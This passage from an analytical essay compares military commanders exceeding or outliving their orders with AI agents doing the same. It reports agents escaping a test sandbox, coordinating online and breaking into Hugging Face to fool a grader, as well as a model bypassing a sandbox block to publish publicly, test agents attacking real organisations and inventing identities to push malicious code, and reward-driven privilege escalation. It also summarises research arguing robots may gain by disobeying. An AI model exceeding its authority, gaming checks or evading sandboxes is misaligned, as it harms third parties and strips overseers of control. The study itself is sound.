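Both faults then count against the same allowance, so drones with a lean of 0.2 beat the fixed order only if σ is below about 0.21. If σ is 0.25, their average loss is 0.103, and the commander would have done better to keep them at the bridge. A boundary helps less with misreading than with a lean, because it stops only the errors that would carry the drones too far downstream.

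Drones can do much better if they know how inaccurate their readings are. Drones with no lean and a σ of 0.4 lose 0.160 if they act on every reading at face value, nearly twice as much as under the fixed order. They lose only 0.055 if they go about a third of the way from the bridge towards the point their reading suggests. In this model, drones with no lean that know their own σ and weigh their readings accordingly never do worse on average than the fixed order. This is a demanding requirement, since the staff officers in the headquarters experiments described earlier felt equally confident whether or not they had understood their commander.

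### When a robot does better by disobeying

The delegation model assumes that a fully informed commander would choose correctly. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what a robot should do when the person giving the orders makes mistakes.

In their model a person gives the robot an order at every step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The person wants the same outcome as the robot but chooses imperfectly:

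P(order) ∝ exp(value of the order ÷ β)

Here a higher β means the person is more erratic. This reverses the scale used earlier for inverse reward design, where a higher β meant a more competent designer. Suppose the person has two choices, one worth 2 points more than the other. They order the better one 73 percent of the time when β is 2, and 98 percent of the time when β is 0.5.

A robot that follows every order can do no better than the person giving them. A robot that infers preferences treats each order as evidence of what the person values and combines it with earlier orders, so individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model of the person is right, the best inferring robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one in every round. The two behave identically only if the person never errs. The more erratic the person is, the more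 the robot eventually gains by disobeying, though the robot takes longer to learn the person's preferences.

The result can reverse when the robot's model of the person's preferences is wrong. In the simulations, the robot scored each action on a list of features that the person might care about. When the list lacked some features that mattered, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the list included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the one that always obeyed.

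A missing feature does this much damage because it makes a good order look like a mistake. Suppose the drones' model has no entry for friendly artillery. An order to stay inside the assigned area then seems to have drawbacks and no benefit, so the software treats it as the commander's error and the drones leave. Kluck was in a similar position. He did not know that the French were free to move troops to Paris, so guarding the flank seemed less important than it was.

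Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model of human preferences is missing features. If the robot uses a simple form of inference, picking whatever preferences make an order most probable, it should almost always agree with the first order it receives, because some set of preferences will nearly always make a single order look best. The robot therefore obeys for a trial period, which was ten orders in their experiment, and checks how often it would have followed each order had it come first. If it would often have disobeyed, its model probably lacks something, and it continues to obey. In the simulations, this test recovered much of what the robot with missing features had lost and caused no loss when the model was complete. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

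Departing from an order is more valuable for drones that have lost their link than for this robot, because their order is hours old and the commander knows nothing about the ford, whereas the person in the model gives a fresh order at each step. But it is also riskier, because the robot learns from a long series of orders and the drones may have only one, so they have little chance to find out that their own model lacks something.

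### What the models leave out

Both models have only one agent, so they omit the harm a departure can do to neighbouring units. Much of the damage from Kluck's departure came from the gap it opened beside Bülow. Squared loss also understates the harm of errors in war, where one wrong move may put a drone in the path of an artillery shell or lose a campaign. Finally, commanders seldom think every possibility equally likely. If the enemy will almost certainly come to the bridge, a fixed order to watch it loses much less than 0.083, so latitude is worth less.

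The main obstacle is that nobody knows b or σ for a fielded system. An armed force could estimate them by running the same software through many simulated nights, asking the commander each time where the drones should have gone, and comparing the answers with where the software sent them. The average difference would give b, and the spread of the differences would give σ. The earlier experiments on officers and language models measured neither. These estimates might not hold on unfamiliar ground or after a software update.

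A commander who guesses where to set the boundary can lose the benefit of having one. Suppose the drones' true lean is 0.4 and the commander takes it for 0.2. The commander then sets the boundary at 0.8, and the average loss is 0.088, slightly worse than ordering the drones to stay at the bridge. If the commander instead takes a lean of 0.2 for 0.4, the loss is 0.040, less than half that of the fixed order. Compared with the right boundary, the two mistakes raise the average loss by similar amounts, 0.013 and 0.011, but only the first, trusting the drones too much, does worse than the fixed order.

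## Initiative that exceeds the authority given

Limits on the drones' freedom to act help only if the drones respect them. An agent that overreaches usually understands its purpose well, but when it meets an obstacle, it treats that purpose as permission to exceed its orders.

### How a purpose turns into a permission

Suppose that, in the bridge example, the commander made the assigned area large enough to include the ford, and that it ends at the border of a neutral country. At 0320, with the link still down, part of the enemy force leaves the ford by a road that crosses the border, runs through the neutral country for a few kilometres and comes out behind the brigade.

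Software that reasons well will correctly infer that the commander would like someone to watch the road. He wants to prevent a surprise, the vehicles on that road could cause one, and nobody will see them coming if the drones turn back at the frontier. The software errs when it concludes from this that he permits the drones to cross the frontier.

That step fails because the purpose covers only one of the things the commander cares about. The limits in his order protect others, usually without explaining them, and he lacks the authority to lift some of those limits. He could extend the assigned area, which he drew himself, but he would exceed his authority if the link came back and he told the drones to follow across the frontier. The Hague Convention of 1907 on neutrality in land war forbids the warring sides to move troops across neutral territory, and a government would normally keep for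 itself any decision to fly military aircraft over it. A drone that inferred the commander's wishes perfectly would therefore still have no right to cross.

The drones' cameras show the benefit of crossing, but not the harm it could do elsewhere. The neutral state might shoot the drones down, or stop trying to keep the enemy off the road. Lawyers disagree about what a warring state may do when a neutral government fails to keep that state's enemy out, which is one more reason to leave the question to ministers.

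A subordinate can make this error even when all three conditions for departing from an order are met: the situation has changed, the commander is out of reach, and staying inside the area may defeat the purpose. Those conditions determine when the subordinate is no longer bound by the task. The control measures normally still apply, because other people have planned around them.

### Steinmetz on another army's roads

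In August 1870 the elder Moltke sent three German armies towards the French frontier. He wanted the Second Army, in the centre, to hold the main French force on the river Saar while the First Army came in on its northern flank and the Third closed in from the south. The First Army's commander, General Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz, was 73 and had become famous four years earlier by winning three battles in three days against the Austrians.

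Steinmetz marched south without waiting for the rest of the plan. He used roads that Moltke had assigned to the Second Army and pushed his troops between that army's infantry and the cavalry scouting ahead of it. On 6 August one of his divisions reached Saarbrücken. Its commander, Georg von Kameke, attacked the heights at Spicheren, thinking he faced only a rearguard, but he had run into a French corps. Other German units hurried towards the firing, and the French withdrew that night. The Germans lost nearly 5,000 men and the French about 4,000.

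Steinmetz had not ordered Kameke's attack, but his march had put the division there. The Germans won the ground, but Moltke lost his chance to trap the French on the Saar. Twelve days later, at Gravelotte, Moltke wanted Steinmetz to hold back, but Steinmetz sent his men into a ravine in frontal attacks that caused thousands of casualties and gained almost nothing. The king put him under the Second Army's commander, Prince Friedrich Karl, and in September sent him home to govern two Prussian provinces.

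Steinmetz understood the purpose, since everyone in the German command wanted to beat the French army quickly. Historians usually explain his conduct by his temper, his faith in attack and his dislike of Friedrich Karl, a royal nephew some thirty years younger. He saw the gap in front of him as an opportunity and the roads as a way to reach it, and he barely considered the neighbouring commander who needed those roads.

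Moltke was fairly tolerant of subordinates who exceeded their authority when things ended well. He wrote after the war that strategy falls silent before a tactical victory and adapts to the new situation. That is sensible advice for a headquarters that has to go on fighting, but a much worse rule for judging subordinates, because it makes their right to act depend on the result.

### François, promoted and dismissed

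General Hermann von François tested that rule four times in three months. In August 1914 he commanded I Corps, part of the German Eighth Army, which was defending East Prussia against two Russian armies. The Eighth Army's commander, Maximilian von Prittwitz, planned to wait behind a river for the first of them. François, whose men came largely from the province, instead took his corps well forward and attacked at Stallupönen on 17 August. When Prittwitz ordered him to stop, he replied that he would break off once he had beaten the Russians. He took about 3,000 prisoners and then withdrew.

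Ten days later, François disobeyed orders again, this time under new commanders. Prittwitz had lost his post after the next battle, and Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff were trying to surround the second Russian army near Tannenberg. Ludendorff told François to attack on 26 August, but François waited until the next day because his artillery had not arrived. On 28 August Ludendorff ordered him to turn north and help the German centre, which was under pressure. François kept going east and stretched a thin line of troops across the Russian escape route. The Germans took roughly 90,000 prisoners in the battle, and his line caught many of them.

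That autumn he went over his next superior's head and complained to the Kaiser about an order to retreat. The Kaiser was impressed and in October gave him command of the Eighth Army. In early November, Hindenburg and Ludendorff asked him for I Corps for an offensive in Poland. He sent a weaker corps instead, and they had him removed.

Each time, François received an order, thought he saw the situation better, and did something else. This worked at Stallupönen and Tannenberg, and historians have judged him favourably. But on both occasions he was in contact with his headquarters and held a current order, so he did not meet the condition that a subordinate should depart from orders only when the superior is out of reach. If the German centre had broken on 28 August, his corps would have been marching away from it, and historians would probably describe him much as they describe Steinmetz.

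It is fairer to judge him by what he knew when he decided. He knew the ground in front of him and the state of the Russians there better than Ludendorff did, but he knew less about the centre, which the order concerned.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and had told each agent to exploit one particular weakness in its target. It intended each agent to work without access to the internet or the other agents.

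Some of them got out. They found one another on an improvised message board, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They downloaded four of its private code repositories.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI reading the record. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6 percent used the board. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined in.

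The agents faced a real obstacle. OpenAI writes in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

Investigators disagree somewhat about what the agents were after. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face said the models were looking for answers to the test (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI's August report gives the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues instead found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours, but believed the grading software would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. The agents therefore wanted to learn how the grader worked so they could fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the flags.

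Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' work. The grader was the main motive for about 60 percent, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30 percent. Twenty-one mentioned helping their peers. These figures should be read with some caution because the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to sort the agents by motive and had no time to check its work closely.

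The agents often recognised that they were outside their limits. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server". Another justified going ahead with "task impossible, peers doing it". One agent refused to take part, and another stopped a fellow agent from emailing a researcher to ask for access. Across all of the about 1,300 transcripts, between three and six agents considered telling a human, and none did.

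This makes the attack an awkward example of overreach, since Steinmetz at least shared Moltke's goal. OpenAI wanted to find out whether its models could exploit a given weakness, but the agents knowingly tried to pass without exploiting it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

### Other limits that agents crossed

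A second OpenAI case is closer to the military pattern. The company asked a model that could work on its own for very long periods to improve a public benchmark for training small language models, and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. Under the benchmark's instructions, participants publish results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model followed the benchmark's instructions instead. When the sandbox blocked it, it spent an hour finding a way around the restriction and then published its results on GitHub.

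Earlier models had stopped at the same point. OpenAI attributes the behavior to the new model's persistence, and also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions. It gives examples but no rate, and it paused internal use until it had added safeguards. It soon closed the posting, but several other participants had already built on the result.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched for similar incidents in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of outside organisations, three in all. Anthropic had given the models a fictional scenario and a hidden flag to capture, set no limits on where to look, and told them that the environment was a simulation without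 internet access. This was false because Anthropic and the contractor running the tests had misunderstood each other.

Three models behaved in three ways when signs appeared that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, recognised a real company and carried on. In two of those runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 realised that what it planned would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. It published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems.
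- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic infers that the models were trying to finish the exercise under a false belief. It says the models that continued after recognising a real system assumed the system was part of the challenge, but it reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. It had given agents from Anthropic and OpenAI a cybersecurity challenge, deliberately allowing them access to the open internet and disabling some of their safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to the institute's figures in Cyber Daily. One model accounted for 17 of the 19 such actions.

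*AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempts failed, and the institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), reports no known real harm. The institute lists five possible contributing factors and does not settle on a motive. One factor, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, is that nobody had told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet.

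### Were the tests to blame?

There is a good argument that these incidents are better evidence of careless testing than of problems with the models. Anthropic calls its three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", and thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. AISI did not state its limits. OpenAI set tasks that nobody could solve and removed the usual safeguards. When it later ran ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions that its customers get, the tendency to break into out-of-scope systems could fall more than a hundredfold.

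This seems right for most of what happened in Anthropic's runs. A person who attacks something after being told that everything in reach is a simulation has made a mistake of fact. The argument is weaker for Opus 4.7, which carried on after working out where it was. It explains little of the Hugging Face attack, where many agents wrote that they were out of scope and then continued. OpenAI itself concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

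The hundredfold drop shows that clear standing instructions can have a large effect, but also that the model's restraint depended heavily on text somebody had to remember to supply. OpenAI had just found that its models follow instructions less reliably as a session goes on. Drones that work alone for four hours also depend on instructions supplied in advance.

A misconfigured test also resembles a war, in which subordinates out of contact routinely act on wrong information. If the drones had an old map with the frontier in the wrong place, they would cross it by mistake, and the neutral state would still have foreign military aircraft overhead.

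Agents also overreach outside tests. ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* describes a software developer in Melbourne who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his agent whether it could move him up. The agent replied that it already had, by cancelling the booking of the person in first place, and it could not undo the cancellation. The agent had understood what the man wanted, and a weakness in the booking system let it act. But the place belonged to somebody else, so he could not have authorized the agent to take it, just as a brigade commander cannot authorize the use of a neutral country's airspace.

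Other cases are harder to classify. In February Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, told an agent to suggest which of her emails to delete and wait for her approval. It started deleting them and continued after she told it to stop. The software seems to have dropped her instruction when it condensed a very large inbox to fit the model's memory. If so, the agent lost the limit rather than overriding it. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian national healthcare database while doing research, a case that came to light in September.

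In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Outsiders can't check those tests, but OpenAI would have had less reason to hold back the model if it had thought only the tests were at fault.

### Why the rates are so far apart

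The rates in these accounts range from one run in 23,500 to more than nine agents in ten, mainly because the investigators used different denominators. Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations and divided by all runs that might have had internet access. AISI counted any unsanctioned action on hard challenges with internet access. The Hugging Face figure of more than 90 percent covers agents that had already spent hours among others looking for ways to cheat.

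A newer figure may be the most useful for ordinary delegation. In October, researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities reported that AI agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2 percent of several thousand test runs. The figure comes secondhand from a blog post, SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). How serious the result is depends on what the researchers counted, since cancelling a stranger's booking and opening one file too many are both oversteps.

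The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 conversations that users had shared online and found 698 in which an agent acted against its user's intentions or hid what it had done. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold in five months, while online discussion of the subject rose 1.7-fold. In the centre's later analysis, which ITWeb also summarises, the total has levelled off but the more serious incidents have risen from 1.9 to 14.1 a month. People share the conversations that shock them, so these numbers cannot show how often such incidents happen, though they may show whether they are becoming more common.

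Nobody knows how often officers exceed their authority either. Steinmetz and François are famous because what they did was remarkable, and there are no stories about the colonels who stayed within their authority.

### Do officers and agents overreach for the same reasons?

The table sets the cases side by side. The motives are what historians or investigators inferred.

| Case | Served the superior's purpose? | Aware of the limit? | Apparent motive |
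|---|---|---|---|
| Steinmetz, 1870 | Yes, in his own view | Yes | Rivalry, faith in attack |
| François, 1914 | Yes | Yes, with the order in hand | Better local view, self-confidence |
| Agents at Hugging Face | No, they wanted a pass | Often | An impossible task, helping other agents |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Partly | It had the instruction | Finishing the job as the benchmark described it |
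| Claude Opus 4.7 | Believed so in two of four runs | Recognised real systems | Finishing the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Believed so | Argued itself out of it | Finishing the exercise |
| AISI's agents | Unclear | Nobody had stated one | Unclear |

In nearly every row, an officer or an agent had a goal, met an obstacle, and got around it by acting where another party had authority. Their reasons differ. An officer who overreaches has a career, a reputation and usually a rival, and his superiors can appeal to all three, but nothing in the record suggests that the agents wanted advancement.

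OpenAI found a plainer cause in its training records. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement, in which a model attempts many tasks and the behavior that earned good scores is strengthened. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post bearing a particular time, but the interface offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and got the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

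The scorer in that exercise rewarded conduct for its result, much as the Kaiser did with François. An army can still reprimand a victorious general because someone knows what his orders were, but grading software that checks only whether the post has the right time has no information about how the time was set. An agent that had stopped at the limit and reported the problem would have scored zero.

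The two cases also differ in scale. Steinmetz was one general, and neighbouring commanders could complain about him. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on the same model, so most had the same dispositions, and those on the board also had one another's example to follow. Armies have peer pressure too. At Spicheren, units from both German armies marched towards the gunfire without orders, which soldiers generally admire. This works when the units that come to help share the purpose of the commander they are helping.

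Training that rewards finished tasks may not be the whole explanation. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that one of its agents, after a reset of its working memory, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them. No task obviously called for this. OpenAI suspects a side effect of training its models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but says it is uncertain, and no other explanation has been offered so far. According to The Decoder, METR has asked companies to investigate what drove the most serious incidents and how training produced it, ideally by letting outsiders do the work.

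## Initiative that drifts from its purpose or outlives it

Suppose the drones are still filming the bridge at 0900, though the brigade withdrew hours ago and the order expired at 0600. The link has been down since 0200. The drones have stayed inside their assigned area all night, and no single decision of theirs looks as bad as crossing a border, but they have continued for too long.

This could be drift, if their software gradually came to treat pictures of the bridge as the goal. It could also be outdated intent, if the order had said "until further notice" and the commander had since dropped it.

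The distinction between drift and outdated intent matters because preventing the first can worsen the second. An agent that holds firmly to its original goal is hard to divert, but it will also be slow to accept that the goal no longer applies.

### Body counts

In 1965 the United States sent ground troops to keep South Vietnam independent and non-communist. Their commander, General William Westmoreland, could not measure progress by the ground he held, because the war had no front line. He chose a strategy of attrition, in which his forces would kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, so the number of enemy dead became the main measure of success.

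Divisions compared their ratios of enemy to American dead, and an officer's chances of promotion came to depend partly on these ratios. A company commander could not see whether South Vietnam was becoming more secure, but he knew that headquarters hoped for a high body count that evening. This gave soldiers a reason to count dead farmers as guerrillas and discouraged their officers from checking.

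The Ninth Infantry Division's Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968–69, was an extreme case. The division reported about 10,900 enemy dead but captured only about 750 weapons. The Army's inspector general later estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of the dead were civilians. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, only 2 percent of respondents called the body count a valid measure of progress, and 61 percent said that units often inflated it.

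Enemy losses gave some information about the war before anyone's career depended on them. But even an honest count would have been a poor guide, because the enemy started most of the fighting and could reduce its losses by fighting less.

Drones could make the same substitution. Suppose their software scores them by the number of vehicles they detect. At 0300 that score is a fair proxy for warning the brigade, because the vehicles at the ford are the danger, but by 0500 the drones may score highest over a supply road far from the withdrawal.

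### Intent passed down a chain

An American officer in Vietnam could serve his immediate superior faithfully and still be far from the president's aim. The president wanted an independent South Vietnam. Westmoreland turned that goal into a strategy of attrition, his divisions turned attrition into a kill ratio, and their companies turned the ratio into a body count. At each level, officers converted the goal from above into something the level below could carry out and report.

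AI agents now work in similar chains, in which one agent splits up a task and hands the parts to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model of the loss. If each handover preserves the principal's intent with probability 1 − ε, the share lost after k handovers is

1 − (1 − ε)^k

If ε is 3 percent, a chain of five agents loses about 14 percent of the intent and a chain of ten loses about 26 percent. The 3 percent is an assumption, and the model does not account for repair. A subordinate who knows the intent two levels up can sometimes notice that the order from one level up has lost part of that intent.

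An experiment on a different kind of loss suggests that the assumption is not far-fetched. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 degraded documents by 25 percent on average over 20 successive editing interactions. The average for all the models was 50 percent. If the damage built up at a constant rate, the three strongest models lost about 1.4 percent per interaction and the whole group lost about 3.4 percent. Most of the models edited Python files without any loss, so the rate depends heavily on the material. An order is closer to ordinary prose than to code, but nobody has measured the rate for orders.

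Information also gets lost on the way back up. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes an agent that told another to find a figure for economic growth on the World Bank's website. The site blocked automated visitors, but the second agent didn't report this, so the first kept sending it back to the same page. A commander whose subordinates report only results has the same problem, because he can't correct an order if he doesn't know why it is failing.

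*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) adds that agents may reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them. Testing each agent alone therefore reveals little about the chain.

### When an agent summarises its own orders

A single agent can lose intent in much the same way. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long job fills the window, the software usually has the model write a summary, discards the rest and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. In effect, the agent hands its order to a fresh copy of the same model.

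Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied what the summaries leave out. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. Although the instructions for the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth nearly all, because each summary drew on the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.8, and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7.

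The researchers then looked at 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. The next summary dropped 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. The agent can usually work out what to build from the half-finished product in its own files, but those files contain no such trace of a prohibition.

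Salle and colleagues report that the agents that cheated in their tests had started before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why they began. For the two models with the largest context windows, scores barely changed however early the software compacted, which means a missing rule would not show up in a score. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives a more direct example, in which a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and not to act until told. The summary mentioned the deletion but left out the instruction to wait. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails, much as Summer Yue's agent had done.

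If the bridge order is summarized repeatedly overnight, the summaries are most likely to keep "watch the bridge" and to drop "stay inside the assigned area" and "until 0600." Losing the time limit alone would be enough to keep the drones there at 0900.

### Measuring drift under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, designed the experiment that most later work on goal drift follows. They had a language model manage a fictional investment fund and told it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each step, which simulated one quarter of trading, the model could buy stocks that served one goal or the other, so every purchase showed which goal it was pursuing.

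In one setting the model traded for 30 quarters while receiving messages that pushed it towards the other goal. These included news articles praising competitors and emails from investors and staff complaining about the fund's direction. Once the model shifted towards that goal, it received favourable articles about the change. No message contained an explicit instruction to change its goal.

In the other setting, it had instructions to pursue the opposite goal temporarily, for example to make money first so that the fund could afford to cut emissions later, and then to switch back. This temporary phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers scored the ten quarters that followed.

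The drift score is the share of the budget the model puts into the right stocks when left alone, minus the share it puts there under pressure. If those shares are 80 percent and 60 percent, the score is 0.2. Zero means no drift and 1 is the maximum. The researchers repeated each test 20 times.

| Model | Drift under pressure, profit goal, plain instructions | After a temporary goal |
|---|---|---|
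| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | None in its purchases, slight failure to sell old holdings |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Substantial |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Almost none in its purchases unless also under pressure, growing failure to sell |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial after only 16 quarters |

The high scores in the middle column need some caution, because a fund manager who listens to investors is not obviously drifting, and the plain instructions did not say whether to listen. When the researchers added that the stated goal was the "one and only goal", drift under pressure nearly vanished. The right-hand column is better evidence because those models already had the stronger wording.

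The models drifted more through inaction than through action, buying the right stocks after the switch but keeping the wrong ones. Arike and colleagues suspect that models tend to repeat behaviour patterns already in their context. Filling the temporary phase with a single repeated token caused little drift, so distance from the instructions was probably not the cause. Replacing the model's own earlier replies with nonsense caused more drift the longer it went on. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

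If this is right, an agent's record of its past actions can replace its purpose, just as a metric can. Drones that have filmed a bridge for seven hours may keep filming it because that is what they have been doing, even if it no longer serves the purpose they were sent for.

### What newer models do

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the newer models showed practically no drift over 30 quarters under pressure. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted as before.

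Each model then took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, with the full record of its trades. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept pursuing the wrong goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents were told to put insured patients first, most models recovered after such a handover, so the size of the effect depends on the task.

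An army would recognise the problem of a capable officer who takes over a unit with bad habits and lets those habits continue. The same problem could arise at the bridge if one drone relieved another at 0400 and used the earlier drone's log as a guide to the job.

Coding agents can also drift when comments in the code argue against a rule they were given. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) planted such comments in a series of 12 programming tasks. One rule told the agents to save time by skipping a repeat security check. GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly kept to that rule.

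The agents usually drifted towards security or privacy, which many users would welcome. But they were still abandoning an explicit instruction because of text they came across while working, and anyone able to edit the code could have written that text. A check on the first task would also have found nothing wrong.

*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models by having agents build complete computer games from a written specification. A typical build took three to eight hours. Another language model then judged whether samples of the work from each quarter of a run still served the task.

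GPT-6 Astra stayed on the goal in all the sampled work, GPT-6.1 Sol in 99.7 percent of it and Kimi K3 in 96 percent. On the largest jobs, GPT-6.1 Sol departed from its original plan more often towards the end, and 91 percent of its work in the last quarter followed the plan. Nearly all of the departures still served the goal, which is the kind of adaptation mission command calls for. In the few real violations, the agents broke instructions about how to work, for example by starting to code when told only to plan. This agrees with what Salle and colleagues found missing from the summaries.

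So the newest models rarely drift from their goal, at least over several hours of building something without pressure to do something else. Bai and colleagues applied no such pressure, and a half-built game is a constant reminder of the goal, unlike a quiet bridge. Their reviewer was also a language model and may have missed subtler departures.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) review 240 testing practices and warn that an agent's objectives may shift under operational pressure. They want some checks, including those for goal drift, to continue after an armed force fields a system. That would work while a headquarters can see what the agent is doing, which it can't when communications are denied.

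### Two men who kept fighting

The Confederate warship *Shenandoah* had orders to destroy the American whaling fleet. Her captain, James Waddell, reached the Bering Sea in June 1865, about two months after Robert E. Lee surrendered. On 23 June he found San Francisco newspapers aboard a captured ship. They reported Lee's surrender, but also an earlier proclamation by the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, that the war would go on. Waddell believed the war was continuing, and between 22 and 28 June he captured about two dozen ships and burned most of them.

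On 2 August Waddell met a British ship that had recently left San Francisco. Her captain told him that the Confederacy had collapsed and Davis was a prisoner. Waddell stowed his guns below deck and sailed for Liverpool, where he surrendered to the British in November.

Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, landed on the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944 with orders to hinder the enemy and not to surrender or take his own life. Major Yoshimi Taniguchi told him the army would come back for him, though it might take three or five years. The Americans took the island a few weeks later, and Onoda went into the hills with three other soldiers.

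In late 1945 the men found leaflets announcing the end of the war, one of which carried a surrender order from the Japanese commander in the Philippines. They studied the order and decided the enemy had forged it. In 1952 an aircraft dropped letters and photographs from their families, which they took for another trick. When Onoda's brother later called to him through a loudspeaker, Onoda concluded that someone was imitating his brother's voice. One of Onoda's three companions left and surrendered, and the other two died in clashes on the island, the last in 1972.

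In February 1974 a young Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda, who said he would stop only on the orders of his superior. Suzuki went home with photographs, and the government found Taniguchi, who had become a bookseller. Taniguchi flew to Lubang and on 9 March read out an order ending Onoda's mission.

Waddell and Onoda each stayed faithful to the last order he trusted after the principal behind it had ceased to exist, so neither drifted in the sense used here. They differed in the evidence they would accept. Waddell stopped when a neutral captain with no reason to lie told him the war was over, while Onoda would accept the news only from his own chain of command.

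Onoda's reasoning about any single leaflet was sound. Suppose he thought it equally likely that the war was over or still going on, and that he would see such a leaflet with probability 0.9 if it was over and 0.8 if it was not, since the enemy might try to deceive him. By Bayes' rule, the leaflet would raise the probability of peace only from 50 to 53 percent. His mistake was to explain each new piece of evidence as another deception, so the evidence never accumulated. He also relied on a single source for new orders, an army that had disbanded in 1945.

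Designers have good reason to make drones verify their orders too, because an enemy who can jam a link may also try to send false orders over it. But a drone that accepts a recall only from the brigade cannot be recalled if the brigade's headquarters no longer exists.

### Agents that do hear of a change

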